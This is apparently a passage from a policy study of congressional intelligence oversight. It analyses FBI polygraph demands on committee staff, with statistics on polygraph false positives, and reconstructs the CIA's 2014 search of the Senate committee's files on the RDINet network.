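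The members' constitutional objection was awkward because their own chairmen had asked the FBI to investigate. Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, mocked them for complaining about questions from an investigation they had requested. Shelby concluded that the request had been a mistake.

Agents also asked staff whether they would take a polygraph. One aide replied that the committee's members would have to decide, according to Dawn's *FBI plans to plug loopholes* (2002). Fox News reported that some 60 employees of Congress and three executive agencies took polygraphs. But the Los Angeles Times wrote that agents had questioned 60 congressional staff, and Marquis's *F.B.I. Inquiry on 9/11 Leak Upsets Lawmakers on Committees* also describes interviews. Fox may have misread the figure.

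A law enforcement official told reporters that the tests were "always voluntary". That was true enough for a senator, who needs no clearance and answers to voters, but it would mean much less to an aide. Under the FBI's later written policy for its own employees, someone who agrees to a test only to avoid punishment has still volunteered, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006). An employee who refuses a compulsory test can lose access to sensitive work, or the job. A congressional aide has the same reason to worry about refusing, since the executive also decides the aide's clearance.

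In early August the FBI asked the Senate committee's members for their phone logs and other documents from June 18 and 19. Senator Fred Thompson objected that the FBI was investigating the people who were investigating it. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Graham told Roll Call that he had not heard from the FBI in months, while Goss believed the case was still open. Charles Tiefer, a former deputy general counsel to the House, argued that the uncertainty suited the administration because it kept members "under the shadow of their never-closed FBI dossiers". The uncertainty does not seem to have troubled members much, since several senators had to be reminded that the FBI had investigated them, though an aide facing a clearance review might have found the investigation harder to forget.

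### How often the test would accuse the wrong person

The National Research Council estimated polygraph accuracy from 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, most of which used mock crimes. It concluded that such tests could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested had not been trained to beat them. It expected polygraphs to be less accurate in real investigations, and even less accurate in screening.

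The council illustrated this with a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one liar and one truthful person are picked at random, the liar's chart will look more deceptive nine times out of ten. It thought this accuracy was higher than the evidence gave reason to expect.

Even with a test that good, the agency has to choose how suspicious a chart must look before it counts as a failure. If the threshold is low enough that 8 of the 10 spies fail, 1,598 innocent employees fail too. Raising the threshold until only 39 innocent employees fail lets 8 of the 10 spies pass.

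The same rates can be applied to a committee with 40 staff, one of whom has leaked a secret.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the leaker fails | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that an innocent aide fails | 16% | 0.4% |
| Innocent aides expected to fail, out of 39 | 6.2 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a failed test belongs to the leaker | 11%, or about one in nine | 57% |
| Chance that all 40 pass | Almost zero | 69% |

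With the sensitive threshold, about six innocent people fail, and the leaker has a one in five chance of passing. If the agency suspends everyone who fails while it investigates further, the committee loses around 15 percent or more of its staff. An official who wanted to get rid of a particular aide would also have a fair chance of finding that aide among those who failed.

Under the strict threshold, nearly every innocent aide passes. But the most likely result is that all 40 aides pass, including the leaker. The committee would then learn very little, because each aide's chance of being the leaker would still be about 1 in 40.

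Both calculations assume that the leaker works for the committee, but nobody knows that when an inquiry starts. In 2002 the suspects included members of Congress and officials at three executive agencies. If the leak came from one of those agencies, about six of the 40 aides would still fail the sensitive test, and investigators might then spend months looking in the wrong branch of government.

A polygraph is more informative when other evidence already points to one person. If phone records and witnesses make it 50 percent likely that a certain aide leaked, then on the same assumptions, failing the sensitive test raises the probability to 83 percent and passing lowers it to 19 percent. The examiner can also ask about a particular conversation on a particular day, which is the kind of question the research covers. This favors testing a suspect late in an inquiry, although acting on a failed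 test would still carry a one in six chance of ruining an innocent person's career.

Research since 2003 has not strengthened the case for polygraph screening. A former CIA officer writes in the Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that a 2004 review by the American Psychological Association and a 2019 assessment agreed with the council that the polygraph relies more on theatre than fact. That wording is harsher than the council's finding about specific incidents but closer to what it said about screening. The council also predicted that better technique would bring only modest gains, because the bodily signals are ambiguous.

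### What the law allows

Congress has barred its own offices from giving their staff polygraph tests. The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 applied to Congress a 1988 act that restricts employers' use of lie detector tests. Under the rules in the Office of Compliance's *Protection from Polygraph Testing* (1996), a member's office or a committee may not require, request or suggest a test, ask about its results, or punish someone for refusing or failing one. The prohibition remains in force and protects job applicants as well as current staff, according to *Polygraph Testing Protections*, a guide from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights.

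The rules have a narrow exception for investigations of economic loss, such as theft. The office must reasonably suspect the particular employee and explain the grounds in writing before the test, so it may not test people at random to look for theft. A leak of an agency's secret is not clearly an economic loss to a committee, so a chair could not safely rely on this exception to test the staff.

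Executive agencies have much more freedom. The regulations preserve an exemption that lets them test congressional employees whose duties involve Top Secret information or special access programs, as long as the test is part of an intelligence or counterintelligence function. Much of an intelligence committee's staff has such duties. The exemption does not oblige an aide to take a test, but the Act does not stop an agency from telling an aide that he or she must pass one to get access to a compartment.

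The published congressional rules do not require a polygraph. The Congressional Research Service described both chambers' requirements in May 2026 and listed clearances, nondisclosure agreements and security briefings for staff, but did not list a polygraph. Any demand for one would therefore come from the agency that controls the compartmented information, and the aide's committee would have to decide whether to accept it or fight for access.

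Staff could also argue that the test's purpose falls outside counterintelligence. The regulations define counterintelligence as protection against espionage, sabotage, terrorism and similar activities, and a search for a newspaper's source fits that definition poorly. An agency would reply that the exemption also covers "intelligence" functions, and that its counterintelligence tests routinely ask about leaks. *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that 2015 guidance from the Director of National Intelligence included unauthorized disclosures to the media among the topics of such a test. A charter that permitted "counterintelligence polygraphs" without defining them would probably allow questions about reporters.

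### Polygraphs in the executive branch in 2025 and 2026

A 2014 directive allowed any executive agency to expand its polygraph program or start a new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2014). In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was using polygraphs to look for employees who had talked to the press, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks* quotes a Reuters report in which six government workers said that managers in three departments had ordered tests even after leaks of unclassified information.

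Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff in the summer of 2026, after journalists reported that the Iran war had run down stocks of important munitions. Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*). At the council's sensitive threshold, about eight of 50 innocent people would be expected to fail. If the sources are right, the examiners probably used a threshold much closer to the strict one, and a leaker in the group would most likely have passed too. The tests may still have frightened people out of talking to reporters.

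In November, the attorney general's chief of staff told political appointees at the Justice Department that a leaker among them had 48 hours to confess, or they could all face polygraphs, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

None of these accounts describes anyone demanding that a member of Congress or a congressional aide take a polygraph. Congress had trouble even learning about the Pentagon's tests. Representative Jason Crow, a member of the House committee, said in September that lawmakers had heard about the tests only from public reports, according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation*.

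Senior officials have not always had to pass a polygraph themselves. Officials told ProPublica that FBI Director Kash Patel exempted his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior staff from polygraphs that people normally have to pass for access to the most sensitive secrets. Defense One republished the report as *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025).

A case at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, went further. In July 2025 its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, asked to join a controlled access program, the intelligence agencies' version of a special access program. Applicants had to pass a counterintelligence polygraph, and he did not, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief’s polygraph failures* (2026). On August 1 the Department of Homeland Security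 suspended the clearances of at least five career employees and a contractor who had helped arrange the test, accusing staff of providing false information, according to a letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). The department may have had evidence for that accusation, but the episode suggests that the consequences of a failed test can depend on who failed it.

The same case weakens any claim that Congress objects to polygraphs on principle. Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), three House Democrats who demanded a briefing on the suspensions, called the test standard practice for people seeking special access. An agency could quote their letter to justify testing one of their own aides who applied for access to a compartment.

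### The security services' case for testing

A single spy with wide access can do enormous harm, and ordinary vetting can miss one for years. The FBI arrested its own agent Robert Hanssen for espionage in February 2001. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the bureau then increased the number of positions subject to periodic or random polygraphs from about 550 to more than 18,000 in four years. An outside commission on the bureau's security had recommended testing everyone with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), including people who did not work for the FBI. The same reasoning applies to congressional aides. If they are exempt while everyone else with access to a compartment has to take a polygraph, a foreign intelligence service has a reason to recruit them.

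Testers also care about what people say during the test, not only about the charts. FBI officials told the Inspector General that more than half of the job applicants they judged deceptive had gone on to confess or admit something. The former CIA officer writing in the Hindustan Times thinks the test is powerful because it gets people to confess. The National Research Council accepted that screening probably deters some wrongdoing and produces some admissions, as long as people believe it works.

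These benefits are real but smaller for this purpose than they sound. The FBI's figure includes any admission that confirmed the examiner's judgment, so it does not show how many spies the bureau caught, and nearly half of those applicants may have admitted nothing. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed his polygraphs while spying for the Soviet Union. The council warned that trained spies are the people most likely to use countermeasures, such as mental or physical tricks that change the readings. Much of what people admit also has little security value. The former CIA officer has seen strong applicants volunteer decades-old drug use and undeclared relationships, the kind of information a resentful agency could use against an overseer.

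The argument for equal treatment is the hardest to answer. Dan Meyer, a lawyer interviewed in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), argues that nobody should get an exception if their position requires a test. But overseers, unlike the agency's employees, are responsible for investigating the agency, so a mistaken or malicious result against an overseer also weakens a check on its power. The argument is also much weaker at an agency that exempts its own leaders.

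### Rules a charter could adopt

**A complete ban** would be the simplest protection. The Congressional Accountability Act already restricts congressional offices' use of polygraphs, so the ban would have to bind the agencies too. The statute could say that no agency may ask a legislator or a member of the committee's staff to take a polygraph, or refuse access because someone has not taken one. Aides would still go through a background investigation and continuous vetting. The executive might claim that the Constitution lets it set any condition on access. But a ban on one method of gathering information would leave the agency free to judge each person's trustworthiness, so it should be easier to defend under *Egan* and *Greenberg* than a law that let outsiders make that judgment. The government would lose whatever deterrence and admissions the tests would have produced.

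**The committee could appoint its own examiner.** This would keep the charts and admissions out of the agency's files and prevent a hostile director from choosing the questions. The test would be no more accurate, though, and Congress would first have to amend the Accountability Act, because a committee may not currently request a test. A chair could also use the examiner against the minority's staff, and an agency that did not trust the examiner could still close the compartment to the committee.

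**Agencies could keep testing, but only on counterintelligence questions, and with no adverse action on the result alone.** Similarly, the National Research Council advised any agency that insists on screening to use a failed test only to trigger a fuller investigation. The FBI already has such a policy, and in October 2005 an official said the bureau had never punished an employee solely because of a polygraph result. But the FBI may move an employee out of a sensitive area while it looks into an unexplained result, and a committee specialist treated this way could miss the committee's whole investigation. "Adverse action" therefore has to include suspending access or delaying a read-in. The fuller investigation is also a problem if it is run by the agency the committee is examining, because investigators would have a reason to interview six innocent aides about their contacts.

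The best default is a complete ban on asking overseers to take a polygraph. With a staff of 40, the test either implicates too many innocent people or finds too little, and a false result does unusually great damage. The ban should be absolute for legislators and for searches for leakers among staff. It should also bind the committee's leaders, because in 2002 the chairmen called in the FBI even though their chambers' rules assigned leak investigations to someone else.

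Congress may have to accept polygraphs as an exception to get into a few extremely sensitive compartments. It could limit the exception to compartments where the agency tests every executive branch official with access and grants no waivers. The charter should set the questions, limit them to sabotage and secret work for a foreign power, and bar any about journalists, whistleblowers or the committee's inquiries. An examiner with no connection to the program would send the result to the chamber's security office, which already handles suspected breaches by staff. The aide would keep access unless investigators found evidence independent of the test.

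Admissions made during a polygraph need a separate rule. If an aide confesses to passing secrets to a foreign government, the confession is evidence, and the agency should be able to seek an emergency suspension immediately. But if an aide mentions smoking marijuana in college, the examiner should leave it out of the report, because it isn't evidence of a security breach.

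## How the CIA came to search the Senate committee's files in 2014

An agency that runs the computers its overseers use may be able to learn about their work without questioning them under polygraph. In January 2014, CIA employees used the agency's control of a computer network to find out what Senate committee staff had read while investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation program. The agency then reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

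Two official reports reconstruct these events and disagree about much of what matters. CIA Inspector General David Buckley's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that five CIA employees had acted improperly. (SSCI is the CIA's abbreviation for the Senate committee.) The CIA's director then convened a board to review those findings. The board's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) cleared all five. The CIA blacked out most names in both reports, so the identities of the people involved are known mainly from journalists' reporting.

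### The bargain of 2009

The committee told the CIA in March 2009 that it would review the whole detention and interrogation program. Its staff normally read agency records on Senate computers in the committee's own secure rooms, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, wanted them to do so again. CIA Director Leon Panetta wanted the staff to work on CIA premises because the records named officers and informants and gave the locations of secret prisons. The committee threatened to subpoena the unredacted records. To avoid a long court fight, the CIA agreed to provide them in a building it leased in northern Virginia.

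The agency built RDINet (the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network) there in June 2009. Centra Technology set it up under a $40 million contract, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*. The committee assigned 15 staff members to the investigation. They could log in only from inside the building, and the CIA owned all the equipment. The majority and minority staffs each had a shared drive on the network for their notes and drafts.

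Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman, Kit Bond, set out their terms in a letter to Panetta on June 2. Only the CIA's information technology workers could have access to the committee's system, and they could not copy or share anything from it unless the committee agreed. Panetta replied two days later that access to the "walled-off" drive "will be limited to CIA information technology staff" unless the committee or its staff authorized more, as letters released by the CIA (2023) show. He added that other CIA employees would need to enter the rest of the network, for example to load documents, and that the two staffs could settle any remaining security concerns.

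On June 12 Panetta wrote that the staffs had agreed on operating procedures, but investigators never found a signed agreement, only an unsigned memorandum from May and an undated set of procedures. Under those procedures, anything committee staff wrote on the drive belonged to the committee, and only the committee could decide what happened to it.

The CIA did not build the separate system that the letters described. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who examined the documents for VICE News, concluded that both sides shared one file server, with settings that controlled who could open which files. The CIA's Accountability Board also found that the agency had not created a stand-alone network, and said the agency used a shared one because it made passing documents to the staff easier. CIA technicians could see the whole network, and the agency's usual security software recorded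 nearly everything the staff did there.

Each time they logged in, staff clicked "OK" on a warning that the agency might monitor their use of the system, that they had "no expectation of privacy", and that all information on the system was government property. The warning had no exception for the committee's drive.

### The 926 missing documents

The monitoring soon led to action against committee staff. In December 2009 it detected activity by one staff member on the network, the details of which the CIA has redacted. The same person later reported bringing a camera into the building and was removed from the investigation. In May 2010 the CIA detected another staff member trying to get around a printing restriction. After these incidents the staff had good reason to know that the agency was watching the network for security violations.

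That same month, the CIA removed 926 documents from the committee's side of RDINet without asking. It said it had put them there by mistake, before anyone had checked whether the president might claim executive privilege, the power to withhold some internal communications from Congress. A committee staff member objected that the CIA had already turned the documents over, and that it should not enter the committee's side or remove anything from it without permission.

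The White House reviewed the documents, and the CIA returned most of them but kept those it considered privileged. Feinstein complained to the White House, which agreed that the agency should have told the Senate first and should not remove documents again. The parties still did not write down what the CIA could do if it found another document in the wrong place.

CIA employees continued to check whether particular documents were on the committee's side. In June 2010, a CIA lawyer promised to limit these checks to whether a document was there. Committee staff sometimes requested the checks themselves, as in January 2011, when a staff member asked the agency to look for documents that seemed to be missing. The CIA later made these routine searches an important part of its defense.

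### How the Panetta Review reached the committee

While the committee investigated, Panetta had CIA employees summarize the records the agency was giving the committee. The agency marked these summaries as privileged internal documents, and they became known as the Panetta Review. They also fell outside the period covered by the committee's document request, which ended on January 22, 2009. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, work on the summaries stopped in early 2010 because the Justice Department had begun its own inquiry into the program. But officials told VICE News that the CIA stopped the work because its employees were finding that the agency had given Congress inaccurate accounts of the program.

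The committee staff found the summaries through a search tool that the CIA had installed at their request, a Google device that indexed the server's files for keyword search. To build the index, it had to read every file, including those meant only for the CIA, but it failed to hide results that a user had no permission to open. Inspector General Buckley found that the settings had been wrong since the tool's installation in November 2009. The CIA team running RDINet learned of the fault in November 2012 and corrected it in April 2013.

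On November 9, 2010, Daniel Jones, the main author of the committee's report, ran a keyword search and found documents he had not seen before. Officials told VICE News that he did not know the documents were off limits. The CIA had already given the committee thousands of documents with the same "deliberative" markings, so he would not have taken the markings as a warning. Jones copied the files and shared them with four colleagues.

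A CIA security team later found that one committee employee had opened at least 166 of the restricted files, starting on the same date. A contractor who worked with the team thought someone had gone straight to the folder and copied its contents, but he did not know how they had found it. Weaver's explanation, based on the team's report, is that the faulty tool was revealing where the files were. An ordinary search could therefore have led Jones to the folder without hacking.

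Feinstein gave a less definite account in January 2014. She wrote to the CIA that her staff had not broken into anything, but that the committee could not determine who had provided the documents or why. Both official inquiries were barred from examining the conduct of Senate staff. The Senate's sergeant-at-arms examined the matter separately, but VICE News reported that the findings had never been made public.

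The staff also printed a copy and took it to the committee's safe on Capitol Hill without telling the CIA. They said they feared the agency would destroy the documents or cut off access, as had happened with other files. But Panetta's 2009 letter had provided for the CIA to review or redact material before it left the reading room. The 926 documents help explain why the staff skipped that step, but the CIA had a legitimate reason to object.

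### The search of the committee's drive

The Panetta Review became much more valuable to the committee in June 2013, when the CIA formally rejected many of the findings in the committee's report. Feinstein believed the agency's own summaries contained conclusions similar to the committee's. On November 26 she asked the new CIA director, John Brennan, for a copy.

Feinstein's request made a lawyer in the CIA's Office of General Counsel suspect that the committee already had a copy of the documents. The lawyer was probably Darrin Hostetler, the deputy general counsel, who said he had asked for the search on Brennan's orders, according to VICE News. The lawyer had also noticed that a draft of the committee's report used language very similar to that of the documents, and had heard that a committee employee claimed to have "seen the real response". The CIA refused Feinstein's request on January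 8, 2014, after White House lawyers confirmed that the documents were privileged. It began searching the committee's files around January 9.

According to the CIA's Accountability Board, an IT worker looked for file names containing "WCR" or "SRT", two abbreviations for the summaries. The worker first searched the database of documents that the CIA had approved for the committee and found nothing. A search of the whole network with an administrator's account found copies on the CIA side and on a drive used by the committee's majority staff. Another search found copies on the majority's shared drive.

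The officer who directed the IT workers, apparently a second lawyer acting on the first one's instructions, gave the Board a written account. This officer had first assumed that the faulty search tool had let the staff open files in a folder reserved for the CIA, and was surprised to find them in the space set aside for the committee's own work. The CIA also had IT workers take screenshots of the folder and show how the staff could have found the documents. According to Buckley's report, CIA workers used a dummy account with the same permissions as a committee employee to see what that employee's searches would return. The Board found no evidence that anyone opened the committee's emails or drafts at this stage.

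### The request for monitoring data

After finding the documents, the lawyers wanted to know who had read or printed them. Around January 10, they asked the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, which investigates spying against the agency, to check the monitoring records for that folder from 2009 through the end of 2013. They told the analysts to look only at activity involving the summaries, and one of the lawyers wrote that this was "not a fishing expedition" into the committee's files.

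That restriction protected the contents of the committee's other files, but the request would still have revealed which investigators had used the Panetta Review, and when. From this, the CIA could have guessed who found its most embarrassing records and whom to question about them. The CIA was also checking whether one of its own people had leaked the documents to the committee. One contractor who looked into this found no evidence of a leak and suspected instead that the committee had obtained them through the search tool.

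The official accounts conflict over what Brennan had ordered. The lawyer who ordered the first search told the Board that Brennan had told him three times between January 10 and 13 to find out how the documents had reached the committee. Buckley found no evidence that Brennan had ordered the request for monitoring data or knew about it when the lawyers made it. The Board blamed a misunderstanding, in which Brennan did not realize what methods would be needed to answer his questions and the lawyer did not realize that Brennan wanted nothing intrusive. But several senior CIA officials heard about both searches on the morning of January 14, and none objected.

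Brennan received a fuller briefing that evening and ordered everyone to stop. He proposed that the CIA and the committee investigate together.

### The review that continued after the order to stop

Brennan's order did not reach everyone in time. One contractor said managers had him keep analyzing the monitoring data on January 15 and 16. Meanwhile, the CIA's Office of Security, which protects the agency's people and systems, began its own review.

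The office asked its Cyber Blue Team, a group of computer investigators, to examine the committee's systems fully. Before the team entered the committee's side of the network, a manager limited it to using the monitoring data that the CIA had already collected. The team searched that data to find out how the staff had obtained the Panetta Review, and reconstructed some of the staff's emails in the process.

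On January 15, the day the team received its instructions, Brennan met Feinstein and Senator Saxby Chambliss, who had replaced Bond as vice chairman. He told them what the CIA had found and said he had suspended further inquiry until he could speak with them. On January 17, Feinstein asked him in writing to leave the committee's computers alone and promised that her staff would stay off them too. The dispute had exposed some of the committee's work and had now interrupted its use of the network.

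CIA employees read the committee's emails despite Director Brennan's order, and three official accounts give different reasons why the Office of Security went ahead. Buckley's full report says that the office, knowing the committee had declined a joint review, asked Brennan's office for permission to proceed alone but did not wait for an answer. His public version, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), says the office was unaware of Brennan's order. The manager responsible told the Board that the order had seemed to apply only to the joint investigation.

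### The crimes report and the public dispute

On February 4 Buckley told the committee that he was investigating CIA employees over the searches and had notified the Justice Department. Three days later the CIA sent the department a crimes report about the Senate staff. An executive order and a 1995 agreement require intelligence agencies to report possible crimes. Robert Eatinger, the CIA's acting general counsel, wrote that the staff might have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by exploiting a software vulnerability to reach the summaries.

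Eatinger had worked at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center while the interrogation program was active, and Feinstein said that his name appeared 1,600 times in the committee's report. According to VICE News, Hostetler helped write the accusation after helping to order the searches. The law may have required the CIA to report a possible crime, but two lawyers with a personal stake in the dispute should not have prepared the accusation. It meant that committee staff might face federal prosecution for using the CIA's search tool.

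Journalists learned of the dispute in early March. On March 11, Feinstein accused the CIA on the Senate floor of spying on her committee, intimidating its staff and trying to stop the release of its report. Brennan answered a few hours later at a public event, saying that claims of "tremendous sort of spying and monitoring and hacking" would turn out to be wrong. He had admitted to Feinstein in January that CIA employees had looked for documents on the committee's side, so he seems to have been denying her description of the search rather than the search itself.

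The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. In its July 8 letter about the CIA employees, it said it had "insufficient basis" to do so on the information then available. Declining to investigate did not establish that either the searches or the staff's use of the documents was lawful.

Buckley gave Brennan his findings on July 18. Ten days later Brennan drafted a letter of apology in which he accepted that the search was "inconsistent with the common understanding reached in 2009". He never sent it, but apologized to Feinstein and Chambliss in person and sent them a letter without an apology. The CIA later released the draft to VICE News by mistake and asked the outlet not to publish it. According to PBS, Feinstein said the search had violated the constitutional separation of powers.

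### Where the two reports disagree

| Question | CIA Office of Inspector General | CIA Accountability Board |
|---|---|---|
| Did the two sides have an understanding about access to the drive? | Yes. Only IT administrators could enter, and only to run the network. | They agreed to protect the committee's work product, but not on what to do about a suspected breach. |
| Did the five employees act improperly? | Yes. Two lawyers and three IT workers improperly accessed the drive or caused others to. | No. They acted reasonably in a confusing situation. |
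| Did the crimes report have a factual basis? | No. It relied on inaccurate information from the two lawyers. | The Cyber Blue Team supplied the basis for it, not the lawyers. |
| Did the IT workers lack candor? | Yes. They did not mention the searches in their first interviews. | The evidence did not support that finding. |
| How many emails did the CIA read? | It searched all of the majority staff's RDINet emails by keyword and read some. | Five, all from one staff member. |

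Buckley's account of the 2009 understanding is more convincing than the Board's. The Board quoted Panetta's remark that CIA employees would need to enter the stand-alone network, but left out his sentence limiting access to the committee's drive. Without that sentence, Panetta seems to be loosening the committee's terms. In the full letter, he distinguishes the drive from the rest of the network and accepts the committee's limit on the drive. The Board was right that the letters contain no procedure for a suspected breach. But Panetta had offered to have the two staffs settle security concerns, and the CIA could have tried that before searching.

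It is less clear whether the first search broke the understanding, because IT workers carried it out and Panetta's letter allowed IT workers onto the drive. But they were collecting evidence for lawyers, not maintaining the network, and the committee's letter barred them from sharing information from its system without permission.

The Board replied that the CIA had routinely searched the committee's side "without controversy". But the staff had requested some of those searches, which is the kind of permission the letters required, and in 2010 a staff member had objected to the agency entering the committee's side on its own initiative. Given past practice, the five employees could reasonably have thought they were allowed to look, but that practice does not show that the committee had agreed.

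Buckley found that the accusation in the crimes report had no factual basis and that the Office of Security's own review did not support it. The Board mostly disputed who had supplied the information. It did not show that Senate staff had exploited a vulnerability, and its instructions did not allow it to investigate whether they had. Buckley also wrote that Eatinger had withdrawn from matters involving the interrogation program before signing the crimes report, but Eatinger told the Board that he withdrew only after Feinstein's speech.

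The Board makes a stronger case about the IT workers' candor. Buckley's investigators kept no recording or transcript of the interviews, which were short and dealt mostly with other technical matters. The investigators deliberately asked general questions, and one could not remember what evidence he later showed a worker. The lawyers had spoken openly about ordering the searches, so the workers had little reason to hide them. The workers may have been evasive, but too little evidence survives to prove it.

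The two accounts of the emails can both be true, because a team can search every email for certain words and then open only five. The Board emphasized that the five contained no substantive discussion. But Buckley's report describes them as messages directing colleagues to particular documents. Such messages are useful to an agency under investigation because they show which records the investigators consider important. The agency could also learn from the search results themselves, apart from the emails it opened.

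### Who chose the Board and what it could examine

Buckley worked inside the CIA, but Brennan could not fire him. The president appoints the agency's Inspector General with the Senate's consent, and only the president can remove an Inspector General, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Director, Central Intelligence Agency* (2014). The office also has legal duties to Congress.

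Brennan set up the Accountability Board in August 2014 and asked Evan Bayh, a former senator and member of the Senate committee, to lead it. The other members were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three career CIA officers, according to statements released by the CIA (2015). VICE News reported that one of the officers was a lawyer from the Office of General Counsel, where two of the people under review also worked. Brennan withdrew from decisions about individual discipline and left them to his deputy, Avril Haines. That reduced one conflict of interest, but his own employees still held three of the Board's five seats.

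The Board's instructions probably affected the result more than its membership did. Brennan asked it to judge the five people named in Buckley's report. Bayh called the reading of the committee's emails "clearly inappropriate" but said none of the five was responsible for it. The Office of Security had read the emails, and the Board was not judging that office's employees. The Board therefore found a clear violation of the committee's work product but held no one accountable for it.

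The Board also used a lenient test. It asked whether each person had behaved unreasonably, not whether the committee had permitted the searches or which response would have been best, and it treated the lack of a signed agreement as a reason to give them the benefit of the doubt. This test is fair for deciding whether to punish an IT worker who followed a lawyer's instructions, but it is a poor way to judge whether an agency respected the independence of Congress, because an agency that leaves the rules vague makes its employees' mistakes easier to excuse.

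Feinstein and her staff told Bayh that his report contained 15 errors and omissions. The CIA released the report a few hours later without correcting them. When Brennan finally replied to 14 questions the committee had sent him in March 2014, he referred it to Bayh's report.

### Whether clicking "OK" was consent

Buckley had referred the CIA searches to the Justice Department as possible violations of two laws. The Wiretap Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to intercept electronic communications. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining government information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what one's authorization allows. The Board concluded that neither law applied.

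The login warning was central to the Board's argument about wiretapping. The Wiretap Act allows an interception if one party to the communication consents, and every time the staff logged in, they had clicked "OK" on a notice about monitoring. The Board also cited an exception for intercepting a computer trespasser's communications, pointing out that the CIA had been investigating suspected access to restricted files.

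This argument works reasonably well for the recording of the staff's activity, because the staff knew from the incidents in 2009 and 2010 that the agency monitored the network, and they kept using it. But the Board wrote that they had consented "for some purposes, not to include the examination of SSCI work product", and it counted emails as work product. By the Board's own account, then, the warning did not authorize the Office of Security to read the staff's emails.

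It is also doubtful that the staff understood how much the agency recorded, and the Board acknowledged that they might not have. Nobody could find their signed nondisclosure agreements or a record that they had received the security briefings the two sides had discussed. Brennan wrote in January 2014 that all the staff with access had been briefed, and he promised to send the materials, but the Board could not confirm that any briefing had explained the monitoring. The staff also could not refuse the monitoring, because they had to accept the warning to do their work.

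The most basic objection is that an aide could not consent to monitoring on the committee's behalf. Feinstein said that no warning inserted by the CIA could change the agency's agreement with her committee. The Supreme Court's decision in *Gravel* supports her position, because it held that a legislator's constitutional privilege belongs to the legislator, even when it protects an aide. If an aide cannot waive the privilege by choice, the aide presumably cannot waive it by logging in to a computer. *Gravel* did not decide that question, though, and a court might treat an aide's consent to monitoring as separate from the committee's privilege.

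The trespasser exception assumes that a Senate employee had entered part of the network without permission, which was the point in dispute. The CIA had supplied the search tool and set its permissions incorrectly. The Board could not determine whether using that tool made anyone a trespasser, because Brennan had told it not to investigate the Senate staff.

On computer fraud, the Board relied more on the lack of a clear agreement than on the warning. It found no understanding that barred a CIA lawyer from searching the committee's side for CIA documents, and noted that the agency had searched there before. It also accepted that the lawyer reasonably believed he was acting for Brennan when he requested the monitoring data. But Brennan's approval could not replace the committee's, because the 2009 letters gave the committee the power to authorize wider access to the drive.

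A prosecutor would still have faced a difficult case. The CIA owned the computers, its IT workers had legitimate administrator accounts, and the limits on their access came from letters rather than a statute. Breaking a promise to a committee can be a serious wrong without being computer fraud. The same reasoning weakens the CIA's accusation against the committee's staff. If the rules were too vague to convict a CIA lawyer, they were probably too vague to convict Jones, since the staff had also used their own accounts and a tool the agency had given them.

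### The CIA's duty to investigate a breach

The CIA had a duty to protect the RDINet network. Federal law requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods, and the director passes that duty to the heads of the agencies. RDINet held the real names of officers and informants. A fault that exposed one restricted folder might have exposed others or let someone take secret records out of the building.

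The lawyer who ordered the first search argued that this duty obliged him to look. The Board sympathized, partly because the lawyer wanted to be certain of a security violation before the agency accused senators' staff of one. A false accusation would have damaged the CIA's relationship with the committee. Brennan was also worried that the staff had secretly removed the documents, and they had taken a printed copy to Capitol Hill.

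But the danger did not require a secret search that week. The staff had obtained the summaries more than three years earlier, and the CIA had repaired the search tool nine months before. The people who had read the summaries held Top Secret clearances, and the CIA had already given them unredacted operational records. The agency's specific complaint was that the committee had obtained privileged internal analysis, a serious matter between two branches of government but much less urgent than a foreign spy on the network.

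The CIA could have preserved the monitoring records without reading them, restricted access to the folder on its own side, and asked Feinstein whether her staff had the documents. It could then have examined the committee's drive with the committee's security officer present. Brennan proposed something similar on January 14, after his employees had searched the drive and begun checking who had read the files. This approach would have given the staff some warning and perhaps a chance to delete evidence, but they would have had trouble hiding much because the CIA's monitoring system had been recording nearly everything they did for more than four years.

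## Setting up a reading room and network for the committee

The CIA's Accountability Board cleared the five employees involved in the 2014 searches but accepted that the agency had set up RDINet badly. In its final report, which the CIA released in 2015, the Board made four recommendations for any later network that connects two branches of government.

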